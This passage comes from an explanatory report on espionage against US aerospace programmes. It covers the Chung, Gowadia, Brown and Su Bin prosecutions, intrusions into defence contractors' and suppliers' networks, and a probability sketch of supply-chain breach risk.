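Chung told agents that he had taken the documents home to write a book and that Novak had given him permission. Novak testified that he didn't recall giving it. He had told his engineers to throw out obsolete papers or send them to storage, and Chung had written him a memo about 14 boxes that were ready for storage. Graber conceded that Novak's testimony did not flatly contradict Chung. She nevertheless upheld Chung's conviction for lying to the agents, because Boeing had a general rule against keeping papers at home and had disposed of old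 papers carefully.

At trial, defense lawyer Bienert said Chung had kept the papers because he was a "pack rat," and showed Judge Carney photographs of a house so cluttered that papers filled the bathtub. Carney called this explanation "ludicrous," noting that Chung had cataloged the papers and selectively destroyed some of them.

The index fits a book better than hoarding, since an author might well want to organize his sources. The appeals court objected mainly that only Chung's own word supported the existence of a book, while ample evidence showed that he had supplied China with technical documents before. His concealment also counts against him, because an author who had permission to keep his sources would have no obvious reason to paint over the user names on them or hide them in newspapers.

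Chung does not seem to have taken the documents for money. The rewards Carney listed were medals and pins from Chinese aviation organizations and an invitation to the National Day celebrations.

On 8 February 2010 a judge sentenced Chung to 188 months in prison, a little under 16 years. He said he wanted to send China a signal to "stop sending your spies here," according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010). He also acknowledged that he did not know exactly what Chung had passed to China over 30 years, as Newsday reported in *Chinese spy gets more than 15 years in prison*, but he considered taking the documents a serious crime in itself. Chung told the court he was not a spy and repeated that he had wanted to write a book. He died of Covid-19 in a federal prison in North Carolina in May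 2020, aged 84.

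## How did Noshir Gowadia sell stealth know-how after leaving Northrop?

Noshir Gowadia, an engineer at Northrop, helped design the exhaust system of the company's B-2 stealth bomber. He left in 1986, and his security clearance ended in 1997. Between 2003 and 2005 he designed a part for a Chinese cruise missile, and in 2010 a jury convicted him under the Espionage Act and the arms export laws. Mak and Chung took documents from their employers. Gowadia also kept classified papers at home, but China paid him mainly for know-how he carried in his memory, which Northrop could not have protected by guarding its files better.

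### An expert on hiding heat

Heat-seeking missiles steer toward the infrared radiation from a jet engine's exhaust, so they can target even an aircraft that barely shows up on radar. A low-observable exhaust reduces the infrared that reaches the missile's sensor, so an attacker has to come closer before the missile can lock on. Like the detection distance of the patrol aircraft described earlier, this lock-on range is sensitive because an enemy could use it to decide how close to get.

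Gowadia was a lead engineer of the system that did this for the B-2, according to Judge Margaret McKeown's appeal ruling, *USA v. Noshir Gowadia* (2014). She wrote that the United States had a "significant operational lead" in controlling how visible its aircraft are. An engineer who had helped build that lead could save another country a lot of trial and error.

Gowadia was a naturalized citizen from India who worked at Northrop from about 1968. Deborah Kidwell, the Air Force investigators' historian, wrote in *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case* that he had Top Secret access there. In the early 1990s he was a contract engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information* states that he did classified work as a contractor until his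 clearance ended in 1997. It doesn't give a reason, so it is unclear whether the work had run out or someone had begun to doubt him.

Accounts also differ on when he started his consulting firm. Kidwell dates it to 1999, while McKeown wrote that he started it shortly after leaving Northrop. Both could be partly right if he worked for himself for years before setting up the company. Its main product was a system for reducing the infrared signature of aircraft, a problem he had also worked on for the B-2.

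### Duties that outlasted the clearance

Most of the supervision of Gowadia ended with his clearance. After 1997 he no longer had to disclose foreign travel and contacts or answer to a security officer, although he knew as much as before.

Gowadia's legal duties continued after he left Northrop. The nondisclosure agreement that cleared people sign does not expire with the clearance, and it was still a crime for him to keep classified papers at home or share their contents. The export rules, which apply to any American, cover "defense services" as well as technical data. He therefore needed a State Department license to help a foreign government design or test a weapon, even if no document changed hands, and he never got one.

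Gowadia could not easily claim ignorance of the rules for classified material. When agents searched his house in October 2005, he told them that he understood those rules and had no such material, according to *Secrets sold*, Peter Boylan's (2005) Honolulu Advertiser report on the criminal complaint. The next day he admitted in writing that he had disclosed classified information.

### From sales letters to a Chinese missile

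Gowadia first used B-2 secrets to advertise his services. In October 2002 he faxed a Swiss defense official an offer to reduce the infrared signature of military helicopters, citing his success with the bomber as proof that he could do it. The fax contained Top Secret information about a US defense system. He also sent Secret and Top Secret information in emails to business people in Israel and Germany about protecting commercial aircraft. He later wrote that he had done this "to establish the technological credibility with potential customers." The disclosures included the B-2's lock-on range, but none of the three potential customers hired him, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Maui man guilty in leak of B-2 secrets*.

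In the 2005 complaint, the FBI alleged that Gowadia had given stealth secrets to eight countries and taught a classified course abroad in 1999. He admitted teaching the course and disclosing classified information in it. But his convictions cover only China, Switzerland, Israel and Germany.

China hired Gowadia and paid for six trips he made there between July 2003 and June 2005. He often traveled without a visa or a stamp in his passport, and he used email accounts under false names. He designed an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to find, helped with tests and analyzed the results. He also gave Chinese officials a presentation and a computer file predicting how the missile, fitted with his nozzle, would fare against an American air-to-air missile. Chinese engineers could have measured their own missile's heat, but Gowadia could also tell them how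 an American weapon would respond to it.

The Justice Department said China paid Gowadia at least $110,000. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that this included $15,000 for a single presentation. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported the government's figure as $84,000. Kidwell puts his total earnings from the missile work and B-2 secrets at about $2 million, but she doesn't explain that figure. It is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which put his firm's gross receipts from all customers at nearly $750,000 for 1999 to 2003, though investigators suspected that he had hidden accounts. The $110,000 figure is better supported, but it is a minimum and covers only China.

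Money seems to have been his main motive. He told investigators, "I did it for the money," and prosecutors tied the China work to the mortgage on a clifftop house he was building on Maui. CBS News' *Prosecutor* put the mortgage at $15,000 a month. Gowadia moved foreign income through three entities abroad, including a supposed children's charity in Liechtenstein.

### How agents caught him

Kidwell wrote that Gowadia's activities came to light after he marketed his services aggressively. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015) summarizes what the FBI knew before it searched his house. Customs officers had x-rayed a shipping container he had sent to himself from Singapore and found an 18-inch stack of papers. Some concerned the B-2, and an Air Force officer judged that the material contained Secret or Top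 Secret information. In April 2004, agents searched him at the airport as he left for Hong Kong and Singapore. They searched him again when he returned and copied his laptop, which held classified information at all three levels.

He kept working for China after the first airport search. One of his espionage convictions concerns a file he emailed to a Chinese agent. The file's name includes the date 20 March 2005, about 11 months after the search. It is unclear from the court order whether agents knew about the China work by then, but although they found him early enough to build a case, they were too late to prevent the transfer.

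The search of his house on 13 October 2005 produced 40 boxes of evidence, including classified documents from his time at Northrop and his years at Los Alamos. He had cut the word "secret" out of one document, and an FBI agent thought he had traced graphs from others. Gowadia therefore worked from documents as well as memory, which means ordinary document controls had failed, though the published rulings do not explain how he got the papers out. The FBI's *Stealing Stealth Secrets* (2006) credits a team in Honolulu that analyzed deleted letters on his computer and connected payments in his bank and tax records. The lead agent said there would have been no case without the team's work.

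### Public information or classified expertise?

At his 2010 trial, Gowadia's lawyers admitted that he had given China the nozzle design but argued that it was based on unclassified, publicly available information. In his opening statement, defense lawyer David Klein said an expert would call the design "common, obvious," according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Trial of accused spy begins*. Klein also said that the nozzle did nothing, and that Gowadia was fine with it if the Chinese thought they were getting more than they were.

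Gowadia testified that cruise missiles did not need infrared stealth because heat-seeking missiles could not shoot them down. He also said the B-2 data in his letters was too incomplete to use and that the bomber depends on evading radar, not infrared sensors. Prosecutor Kenneth Sorenson replied that American forces shot down cruise missiles with heat-seekers "all the time," and that China would not have wanted the nozzle otherwise. Sorenson also said adversaries could use the B-2 data to find ways to counter the bomber.

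The trial judge, Susan Oki Mollway, did not let Gowadia challenge the government's classification decisions, which limited the defense's ability to argue that the material was unclassified. But on the export charges, as at Mak's trial, prosecutors had to prove that the information was not public. The jury convicted him on all of those charges, so it evidently rejected the claim that he had sold only public knowledge.

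After a 41-day trial, the jury found Gowadia guilty on 14 counts and not guilty on three on 9 August 2010. Prosecutors had dropped four other counts before the trial.

| Charge | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting design help and technical data to China, and conspiring to do so | 2 | 0 |
| Giving China classified information to aid it | 2 | 1 |
| Giving classified information to people not entitled to it | 3 (Switzerland, Israel, Germany) | 2 (a presentation to China) |
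| Exporting technical data to Switzerland, Israel and Germany | 3 | 0 |
| Keeping classified documents | 1 | 0 |
| Money laundering and false tax returns | 3 | 0 |

The jury acquitted Gowadia on three counts, all involving disclosures to China. Two concerned a 2003 talk and its slides, and the third concerned an emailed file. The jurors apparently weighed each item separately and did not assume that everything he told China was secret.

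Judge Mollway sentenced Gowadia, then 66, to 32 years in prison on 24 January 2011. She said, "He broke his oath of loyalty to this country" (Associated Press, 2011).

### The appeal over his statements

Some of the strongest evidence came from Gowadia himself. Over 12 days in October 2005, he talked to agents for about 60 hours, first at home, then at a Maui police station and then at the FBI office in Honolulu. He also wrote more than 70 pages of notes. In one statement, he admitted helping China make a cruise missile and wrote, "What I did was espionage and treason." Agents arrested him on 26 October.

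Officers must bring an arrested person before a judge without unnecessary delay, and a court can exclude a confession obtained during an unreasonable delay. Gowadia argued on appeal that this rule applied before his formal arrest because he was already detained during the interviews. McKeown disagreed, because agents had repeatedly told him he could leave and he drove himself to the police station. In Honolulu he went back to his hotel every night, and the government moved him to a nicer one when he complained about it.

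Klein had told the jury that agents coerced the statements, but on appeal Gowadia did not claim that they were involuntary. The appeals court upheld his convictions in July 2014, and the district court rejected a further challenge the next year.

### Why a company cannot lock up know-how

After the verdict, Sorenson told reporters that the case was unique because "we litigated know-how," the Taipei Times reported. He said the country would be in trouble if people could sell knowledge that came even partly from classified programs without facing criminal penalties. That would cover even the general skill that any engineer gains from working on a secret aircraft, though much of it is in textbooks. The jury had to decide a narrower question, whether the particular help and information that Gowadia sold were public.

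The usual protections, such as bag searches and software that flags an employee who copies 500 drawings, work on documents and files. But Gowadia drew the nozzle, a new design for a Chinese missile, on his own equipment years after he had left Northrop, so the company had no copying to notice. China still paid for his expertise, even though he had been out of Northrop for 17 years and without a clearance for six when he began traveling there.

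The remaining safeguards are the law, people who report what they hear, and investigators who notice travel, payments and messages. The law deters only people who expect to be found out. Gowadia was fairly easy to find because he wrote to potential customers around the world and carried classified material through airports. A more discreet expert, with one customer and no papers, would have left much less for customs officers or the FBI to discover. Such a case would also be harder to prove, since prosecutors relied on Gowadia's emails, slides and handwritten admissions.

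### Gerald Brown, a recent allegation

Prosecutors have since accused a former Air Force pilot, Gerald Brown, of selling know-how to China by training its military pilots without a license. If he did, the training was an illegal defense service, like Gowadia's design work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested, Charged with Providing Defense Services* describes his arrest in Indiana on 25 February 2026. Brown had flown fighters and ground-attack jets, and later taught US pilots in simulators for two defense contractors, including for the F-35 stealth fighter.

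Prosecutors say Brown negotiated the job through an intermediary with Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to hack American defense contractors. Brown went to China in December 2023 and allegedly answered questions about the US Air Force for three hours on his first day. He stayed for about two years and taught courses on electronic warfare and suppressing air defenses for more than $18,000 a month, according to court filings described by Kyle Rempfer (2026) in *Retired fighter pilot taught Chinese airmen secret US tactics, feds say*. Prosecutors also allege that he traveled to South Korea in 2024 to collect documents for Chinese intelligence, so he is accused of more than sharing what he remembered.

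It is unclear how much the former F-35 instructor could have revealed. In Brad Lendon's *Former US F-35 instructor charged with conspiring to train Chinese military*, Peter Layton, a former Australian air force officer, said that a simulator instructor may have taught only takeoffs, landings and instrument flying, "so possibly no tactics." Carl Schuster, a former US military intelligence official, thought that China would learn how American pilots train even from an instructor's instincts in mock combat.

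The FBI had contacted one of Brown's colleagues in China by January 2024, a month after Brown arrived, but it did not arrest Brown until he came home two years later. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say that prosecutors have misconstrued his work, according to the Hindustan Times' *The former Air Force pilot who was allegedly recruited*. In April 2026 he left jail on a $200,000 bond for house arrest in Minnesota, and in May he was still awaiting trial.

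## How did Su Bin and his partners steal aircraft data over the network?

Mak, Chung and Gowadia took technology from companies that had hired them. Su Bin, the Chinese aircraft businessman from the Brown case, helped two Chinese military officers take it from outside, through company computer networks. He told them whom to target, picked files from the lists they sent him, and explained what the files were worth. His emails and guilty plea document the theft well, but the best-known figure for its size, 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft, comes from the hackers themselves.

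### A small supplier and two officers

Su ran Lode-Tech, which had a handful of employees and specialized in cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that run through an aircraft. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations helped investigate him, and its *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* describes how he built close contacts across the global defense industry. He lived in Canada, did business with American companies and traveled in and out of the United States for years.

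The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* describes his partners only as two Chinese citizens living in China. Prosecutors later called them military officers, and John Carlin, the department's head of national security, said they were in the Chinese air force in its *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Prosecutors did not name or charge them in Su's case. The department's announcements date the conspiracy from October 2008 to March 2014, but the plea agreement gives an end date of May 2014.

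### Choosing 146 entries from 1,467 pages

On 14 December 2009 Su sent one of the hackers an email with the subject line "Target." The attached file contained the names and positions of American executives, a website and a phone number. Three days later he sent email addresses and the names of four people connected with a European company. Details like these can help an intruder choose which accounts to attack, but Su did not admit how the hackers used them.

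Once the hacker had broken into a company's computers, he sent Su directory listings, which show the names of files and folders but not their contents. On 21 January 2010 he sent several for the C-17, one of them 1,381 pages long, and asked Su what the files were and which were important. Within a week Su sent back a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. At least 19 of the highlighted names referred to tests. These numbers come from an FBI agent's declaration in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Su admitted in his plea that he had marked the useful files and that the hacker then stole the data Su had identified.

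Su also worked on the stolen data. In February 2010 he sent the hacker a document listing prices for categories of C-17 data. He had shown some of the stolen files to experts in China and reported that nobody had seen anything like them before. In 2012 he translated parts of an F-35 test plan into Chinese.

### Why the hackers needed someone who knew aircraft

One file in the C-17 listings was called "LRU Testing Summary 2008.pdf." An LRU is a line-replaceable unit, a part that mechanics can swap quickly without taking the aircraft to a workshop. A hacker who doesn't know such terms has to guess which files are useful, or copy everything and sort it later, which takes longer and gives the company more chances to notice. Su could judge many files by name, which let the hacker spend his time on the useful ones.

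Before sentencing, Su's lawyers argued that he had played a minor role and that the hackers could have managed without him. Prosecutors answered that the hacker could break into a company but relied on Su to tell him which company to choose, what to take and why it mattered. The emails support the prosecutors, since the hacker had asked Su for this help. But they don't show that Su was irreplaceable, and another aerospace engineer could probably have read the same lists.

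The operation therefore combined network intrusion with human intelligence gathering. Su used his knowledge of the industry to write requests for the hackers to fill, whereas in the earlier cases officials in China wrote the requests and an insider fetched the documents. Su supplied much of what an insider would have known, but he had learned it by selling parts and meeting people, and no clearance process or insider-threat program at Boeing covered him.

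*Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC* (Carr, 2014) recommends that companies study a foreign state's research priorities, work out, as Su did, which files that state would most want, and protect those first.

### How much they took

The counts of 630,000 files and 65 gigabytes come from the hackers' own messages, which The Register (2014) and other outlets reported from the criminal complaint. AFOSI repeats the number of files as fact. Accounts differ on what the 65 gigabytes covered. AIN's *Two-Year Legal Saga Of Chinese Cyber Hack Of U.S. Military Aircraft* (2016) says the data came from dozens of military projects over two years, while Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War*, as quoted by OODA Loop, says it came from the C-17 alone.

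At sentencing, prosecutors cited one hacker's much lower claim of 85,000 C-17 files and did not explain the difference. Su admitted neither number, and the plea agreement doesn't give a file count. The hackers also had a reason to exaggerate, since impressive results could help them get more funding. In November 2011, Su edited a report that asked for support to finish the work on another stolen project.

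The evidence that they got into Boeing's computers is much stronger. FBI agent Noel Neeman compared one of the C-17 listings with Boeing's systems, found that it matched in detail, and concluded that the data had come directly from Boeing, according to The Washington Times (2014). A matching list shows only that the hacker could see the folders, but Su's guilty plea and the stolen documents confirm that the hacker also took files.

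Those documents included seven technical orders, the Air Force's official instructions for operating and maintaining an aircraft. Colonel Amanda Myers, who managed the C-17 program, estimated that the seven had cost about $1.9 million to produce. A defense expert, Timothy Sestak, put the cost at about $742,000, but he had not examined the documents and did not fully explain his calculations. Both estimated the cost of writing the manuals, which may be very different from their value to China.

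In the complaint, investigators also linked 220 megabytes of data to the F-22 stealth fighter and alleged that the group had taken data on 32 American projects. The clearest F-22 example is a presentation on the device that pushes missiles out of the aircraft's weapons bay. The F-22 carries its missiles inside because hanging them from the wings would make it easier to detect. Nicolas DeSimini, the engineer who wrote the presentation for the supplier EDO, said a reader could use its diagrams to reverse-engineer much of the design. The FBI showed him five images from the presentation, which had more than 140 pages, so it is unclear how much of it the hackers had.

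The F-35 test plan was a larger piece of work, taking nearly 60,000 hours according to John Korstian, who was responsible for creating it. It set out how many aircraft Lockheed Martin and its partners would build for testing, which parts they would test and with what instruments. Korstian noticed that the copy in Su's email had pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when he finished his version in 2001, so the thieves probably had a later edition. Prosecutors could not always tell whose computers a file had come from, because many companies shared the work on these aircraft. Su's group was not the only one to steal from the F-35 program.

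### The hackers' account of their methods and costs

In reports quoted by the security writer Paganini, the hackers claimed they routed their traffic through at least three countries, at least one of them not friendly with the United States. That would make it harder for American investigators to get records from every country along the route. The hackers also reported setting up relay points in the United States, France, Japan and Hong Kong, and receiving about $1 million to build a team and infrastructure outside China. Su admitted in general terms that his partner had used techniques to avoid detection, but he did not confirm these details.

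*Chinese hacker nailed in theft from Boeing* (Weaver, 2014) reports that one hacker put the cost of a year-long operation at 2.7 million yuan, or roughly $440,000. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it was small compared with the cost of the original work. At the $200 an hour Myers used for engineering on the C-17, the 60,000 hours behind the F-35 test plan would have cost about $12 million.

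Sciutto wrote that the group had "unfettered access" to Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered it. If so, the hackers had time to go back for particular files after Su had studied the lists. Su's emails are consistent with this, since he and the hacker were still exchanging C-17 material two months after he marked the long list.

### Was any of it classified?

Nothing in the plea agreement or the prosecutors' sentencing filing shows that any of the stolen files were classified. Much of what was stolen was export-controlled technical data. The State Department confirmed this for one of the C-17 technical orders, a flight manual covering the aircraft's mission computer. Many of the technical orders also carried a Defense Department notice restricting their distribution to the department and its American contractors. Under today's rules they would very likely count as controlled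 unclassified information (CUI).

DeSimini's presentation carried a proprietary label and an export warning. Lockheed Martin and EDO also restricted access to their computers and buildings and made employees sign confidentiality agreements. Similar measures helped Boeing's documents qualify as trade secrets in Chung's case. But a confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, and an export warning doesn't stop a hacker from copying the file. Su and his partners noted the export restrictions in some of their reports on the value of the data, possibly as a selling point.

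The only suggestion that the stolen material was classified comes from the thieves. In a report on a military project that prosecutors called only "Project A," Su and his partners said the documents had the "highest-level classification" they had seen from the US military. Prosecutors quoted this to show that Su knew he was working for the Chinese military, and did not claim that the description was accurate. They charged him with computer intrusion and with conspiring to steal trade secrets and break export laws, and none of these charges required the information to be classified.

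### Who was supposed to buy the data?

The complaint alleged that Su had tried to sell some of the data to state-owned Chinese companies, according to the Inquirer's *Chinese man accused of hacking into US computers*. In his plea, Su admitted that he had wanted to profit from selling the data, but he did not admit to completing a sale. He later insisted that he had earned nothing. Prosecutors did not produce evidence that he was paid, and argued instead that stealing the data was a serious crime whether or not he sold it.

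The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems* states that the partners addressed reports to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, its intelligence branch. Su's lawyers disputed that he had worked for the military. They pointed to file data that recorded only one second of editing on a report naming the department. The FBI agent replied that saving a document under a new name resets the recorded editing time. Su had already admitted editing the report.

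Carr called the arrangement "Espionage-as-a-Service," a private business that steals secrets for customers. Su set prices and looked for buyers, which fits that description, but his partners were apparently serving officers, so the business was at most partly private. Su could have hoped to make money while they gathered intelligence for the state.

### Arrest, plea and sentence

Canadian police arrested Su on 28 June 2014 at the FBI's request, a day after the date of the complaint. A Canadian court denied him bail, according to eWeek's *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network*. In August, a grand jury in Los Angeles indicted him on five counts with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Grand Jury Indicts Chinese National In Computer Hacking Scheme* (2014).

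After more than a year and a half, Su waived extradition and went to the United States in February 2016. On 23 March he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, which carried at most five years in prison, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other charges. They asked for a sentence of 57 months and a $100,000 fine, while Su asked for 30 months.

On 13 July Judge Christina Snyder sentenced Su to 46 months and fined him $10,000. For someone with no criminal record, 46 months is the bottom of the federal guideline range for the export offense alone, after credit for pleading guilty. Snyder may therefore have rejected some of the extra time that prosecutors wanted for the cost of the documents and the benefit to China. Prosecutors had agreed to recommend that Su's time in Canadian detention count toward his sentence. If the allegations against Gerald Brown are right, Su was again acquiring American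 military expertise by 2023.

### Did the C-17 files help China build the Y-20?

China's Y-20 is a large military transport aircraft that looks much like the C-17 and first flew in January 2013. The resemblance has led to claims that the Chinese used Boeing's data to design it. They had the opportunity, because the servers that the hackers reached held the detailed files needed to make the C-17's parts, and Su showed some of the stolen material to experts in China.

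However, neither the plea agreement nor the prosecutors' sentencing filing mentions the Y-20, and neither contains evidence that the files reached its designers. When Su's group wrote that stolen data would be vital in "speeding up the development" of a Chinese equivalent, it was referring to Project A. The two aircraft could also look alike because they do the same job. A transport that loads heavy vehicles through a rear ramp needs a wide body close to the ground, with a high wing and tail out of the way.

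The timing also limits what the theft could have contributed to the Y-20. By the time Su marked the C-17 files, three years before the Y-20's first flight, its designers had probably settled the basic shape. Test results and manuals could still have helped them check their calculations or avoid known problems. The Y-20 plausibly benefited in this way, but showing this would require tracing a particular feature or test method to a stolen file.

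## What else has been taken through contractors' and suppliers' networks?

Su Bin's partners took their C-17 files from Boeing itself. Other intruders have broken into airlines, shipping companies, a research contractor for the Navy and a small Australian engineering firm several levels of subcontracting below the F-35's manufacturer. Most of the material they are known to have taken was unclassified. These cases are less well documented than Su's because the evidence comes from government reports, officials and the press rather than court records.

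### Early reports of stolen weapons designs

In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the Defense Department and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information." The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, released in 2014, quotes the warning. The board worried that an adversary could copy the designs, and could also learn how American forces use their weapons and so save years in developing ways to counter them.

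The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare* cites earlier reports, prepared for the Pentagon, that Chinese hackers took designs for the F-35, two missile defense systems (the Patriot PAC-3 and THAAD) and the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship. The list doesn't show how much data was taken, from which company or how useful it was.

The claim that some of the F-35 data was classified comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor. Fortune (2017) wrote that they showed Chinese hackers had compromised "top secret" data on the aircraft. If so, that theft was an exception.

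The Senate committee also cited a May 2013 Bloomberg investigation into the defense contractor QinetiQ. Bloomberg reported that Chinese military hackers had reached almost every part of the company's American operations, including offices in Albuquerque whose engineers worked on satellite espionage. The theft reportedly put at risk technology for drones, satellites, military robots and the Army's combat helicopters. The committee repeated these findings without adding evidence of its own.

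### The companies that move American troops

The committee's own investigation concerned US Transportation Command, which relies heavily on private companies to move American forces around the world. Commercial airlines provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity, partly through a program in which they promise aircraft for emergencies in return for preference for peacetime military business.

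Intruders had been getting into these companies for years. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors* gives three examples, all of which it attributes to the Chinese military:

- Between 2008 and 2010, intruders took emails, documents, passwords and computer code from one contractor.
- In 2010 they took documents, flight details and passwords for encrypted email from an airline in the emergency program.
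- In 2012 they got into several systems on board a commercial ship working for the command.

The intruders could probably have learned about the military's movements without reaching any classified network. The head of the command estimated that more than 90 percent of the information about deploying and supplying forces passed through unclassified systems.

Little of this material would help anyone build a weapon. The committee was more worried that China could use its access to delay American forces in a war, because stealing files from a network takes similar skills to disrupting it. However, none of the three examples involved sabotage.

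The committee counted about 50 intrusions and other incidents aimed at Transportation Command's contractors from June 2012 to May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat," a term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China, and the command knew about two of them. The committee said the 20 occurred within a single year, although one passage of its report extends the period to August 2013.

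### What the contractors did not report

The command had tried to prevent this. In 2010 it began adding a clause to its contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions, and by late 2012 the clause covered more than 80 companies. By August 2013 the command had received two reports, both from companies that believed the clause did not require them to report but did so anyway.

To find out why there were so few, the committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013. Eight said they knew of none, though they may not have noticed any. The other three listed 32, including one from that August. The FBI or the Defense Department linked 11 of these to state-backed groups, and the command had heard about one.

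The three companies had different reasons for not reporting intrusions. The first had suffered 24 of the 32 intrusions, but its contract included the reporting clause only as an option, which the command had never exercised. The second thought the clause covered only one network, which a subcontractor ran. When the committee pressed it, it found that it also kept contract documents on its own systems and on several other subcontractor networks. The third, an airline, decided that none of its four intrusions met the threshold for reporting, but reported one as a precaution.

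The wording of the clause was partly to blame, because it applied to intrusions that "affect" Defense Department information. The command took that to mean any break-in that gave access to a computer holding such information, while some companies thought they had to report only if an intruder had stolen or altered the information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it as the command did. Companies also had trouble recognizing state-backed intruders. One company could not tell who was behind four intrusions until the Defense Department linked them to a state-backed group.

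A contractor could have complied with the clause without reporting a serious intrusion, because the clause did not cover networks that held no military data at the time. Many of the airlines that had promised aircraft for emergencies flew few or no military flights in peacetime. An intruder could break into such an airline's booking or scheduling system years before a war and remain there, and the airline would have had no duty to tell the command. A law passed for the 2013 fiscal year required cleared contractors to report intrusions, but only on networks with Defense Department information that needed enhanced protection.

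Government agencies also failed to tell the command about intrusions they knew of. The FBI knew of 15 incidents that it linked to state-backed groups, nine of them confirmed break-ins, and the Air Force's investigators knew about 11 of the 15. The investigators needed the FBI's permission to share the information, but nobody requested that permission. Contractors had reported 10 successful intrusions to the Pentagon's Defense Cyber Crime Center through a voluntary program, but the center did not normally reveal victims' names. The command did not give the FBI a list of its contractors until 30 January 2014, when the inquiry was almost over.

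At a later Senate hearing, General Stephen Lyons, who then led the command, cited stronger contract language and more self-reporting by commercial carriers as signs of progress. But according to MeriTalk, he also said these companies could not withstand an attack by a sophisticated state-backed group.

### An Australian firm with one IT employee

In July 2016 an intruder entered the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 30 gigabytes of files on military projects. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet bomb ship plans* describes the investigation. The article is based on a talk by Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The firm had one IT employee, and Clarke said it was four levels of subcontracting below companies such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

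The files concerned the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb and several Australian naval vessels. One diagram of a new ship was detailed enough for a reader to measure the distance between the captain's chair and the navigator's. American export rules covered much of the material. The company had been vetted under those rules, but Clarke said the vetting was not very thorough.

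Christopher Pyne, the defense industry minister, told ABC Radio that, fortunately, the stolen data was commercial and not classified, according to ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen*. Clarke, in his talk, called the compromise "extensive and extreme." Both descriptions can be accurate, because a foreign navy can learn a lot about a ship from unclassified files.

The intruder did not need to be especially skilled. Defence Connect reported that the firm had never changed the default passwords on some of its internet-facing services. The intruder began taking data about two weeks after breaking in. A partner organization, which Clarke did not name, noticed the activity that July but took until November to complete the legal steps needed to warn the Australian government. The intruder was still active in the network when the warning came, about four months after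 the break-in.

The firm nearly turned away the investigators who had come to help it. They arrived unannounced, and when staff called two official hotlines to check who they were, the operators at both said it was a scam.

Investigators learned what the intruder took mainly by luck. Nobody had restarted one server, so its memory still held a trace of the command used to package the files. Clarke said his team often finishes an investigation without knowing what an intruder took, or whether anything was taken. Published totals for stolen data therefore leave out an unknown number of thefts.

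### Why one weak supplier can be enough

A prime contractor, the company with the main contract for an aircraft, cannot make every part itself, so it sends drawings to smaller firms, which may send some of them on to their own suppliers. A thief can take a drawing from any company with a copy, so the prime contractor's defenses offer little protection if a small supplier keeps the same file on a poorly run server.

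Suppose that 50 firms hold a drawing and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that none of them is breached that year is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one is breached is about 64 percent. If the prime contractor had sent the drawing to only three firms, that chance would be about 6 percent.

The risk is rarely spread so evenly. If 49 of the firms cut their risk to 1 percent but a careless one still has a 40 percent risk, the chance of at least one breach is about 63 percent. Cutting that firm's risk to 1 percent as well would lower the overall chance to just under 40 percent. The prime contractor would gain more by finding its worst supplier and improving that firm's security than by asking the other 49 to improve further.

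The least realistic assumption in this calculation is independence, because suppliers often share the same weaknesses. Many small firms hire an outside company to run their computers and give it an account on their network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *ACSC Threat Report 2017* (2017) describes how intruders used such an account to get into the Australian arm of a multinational construction services company. That year the center was also responding to break-ins at several global IT providers, where one compromise could give intruders access to many customers' networks.

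If all 50 suppliers used the same IT provider, and attackers could reach them only through that provider, they would share a single 2 percent chance of being breached each year. The chance of losing the drawing would fall from 64 percent to 2 percent, but a breach would expose all 50 firms at once. The average number of breached firms would still be one a year.

Determined intruders, however, raise the odds of a breach. A state that wants a particular drawing can try one supplier after another until it gets in, and can use what it learns at one to deceive the next. A firm that holds such a drawing probably faces a higher risk than an ordinary company of the same size. The 64 percent figure therefore illustrates how risk accumulates and is not an estimate for any real aircraft.

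The problem also affects large companies such as Boeing and QinetiQ, which both had far more than one person looking after their computers.

### Submarine secrets on an unclassified network

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island, according to American officials who spoke to The Washington Post. The officials didn't name the contractor or say how the theft was discovered, and it is unclear how long the hackers had access. Investigators attributed the theft to a branch of China's Ministry of State Security in Guangdong.

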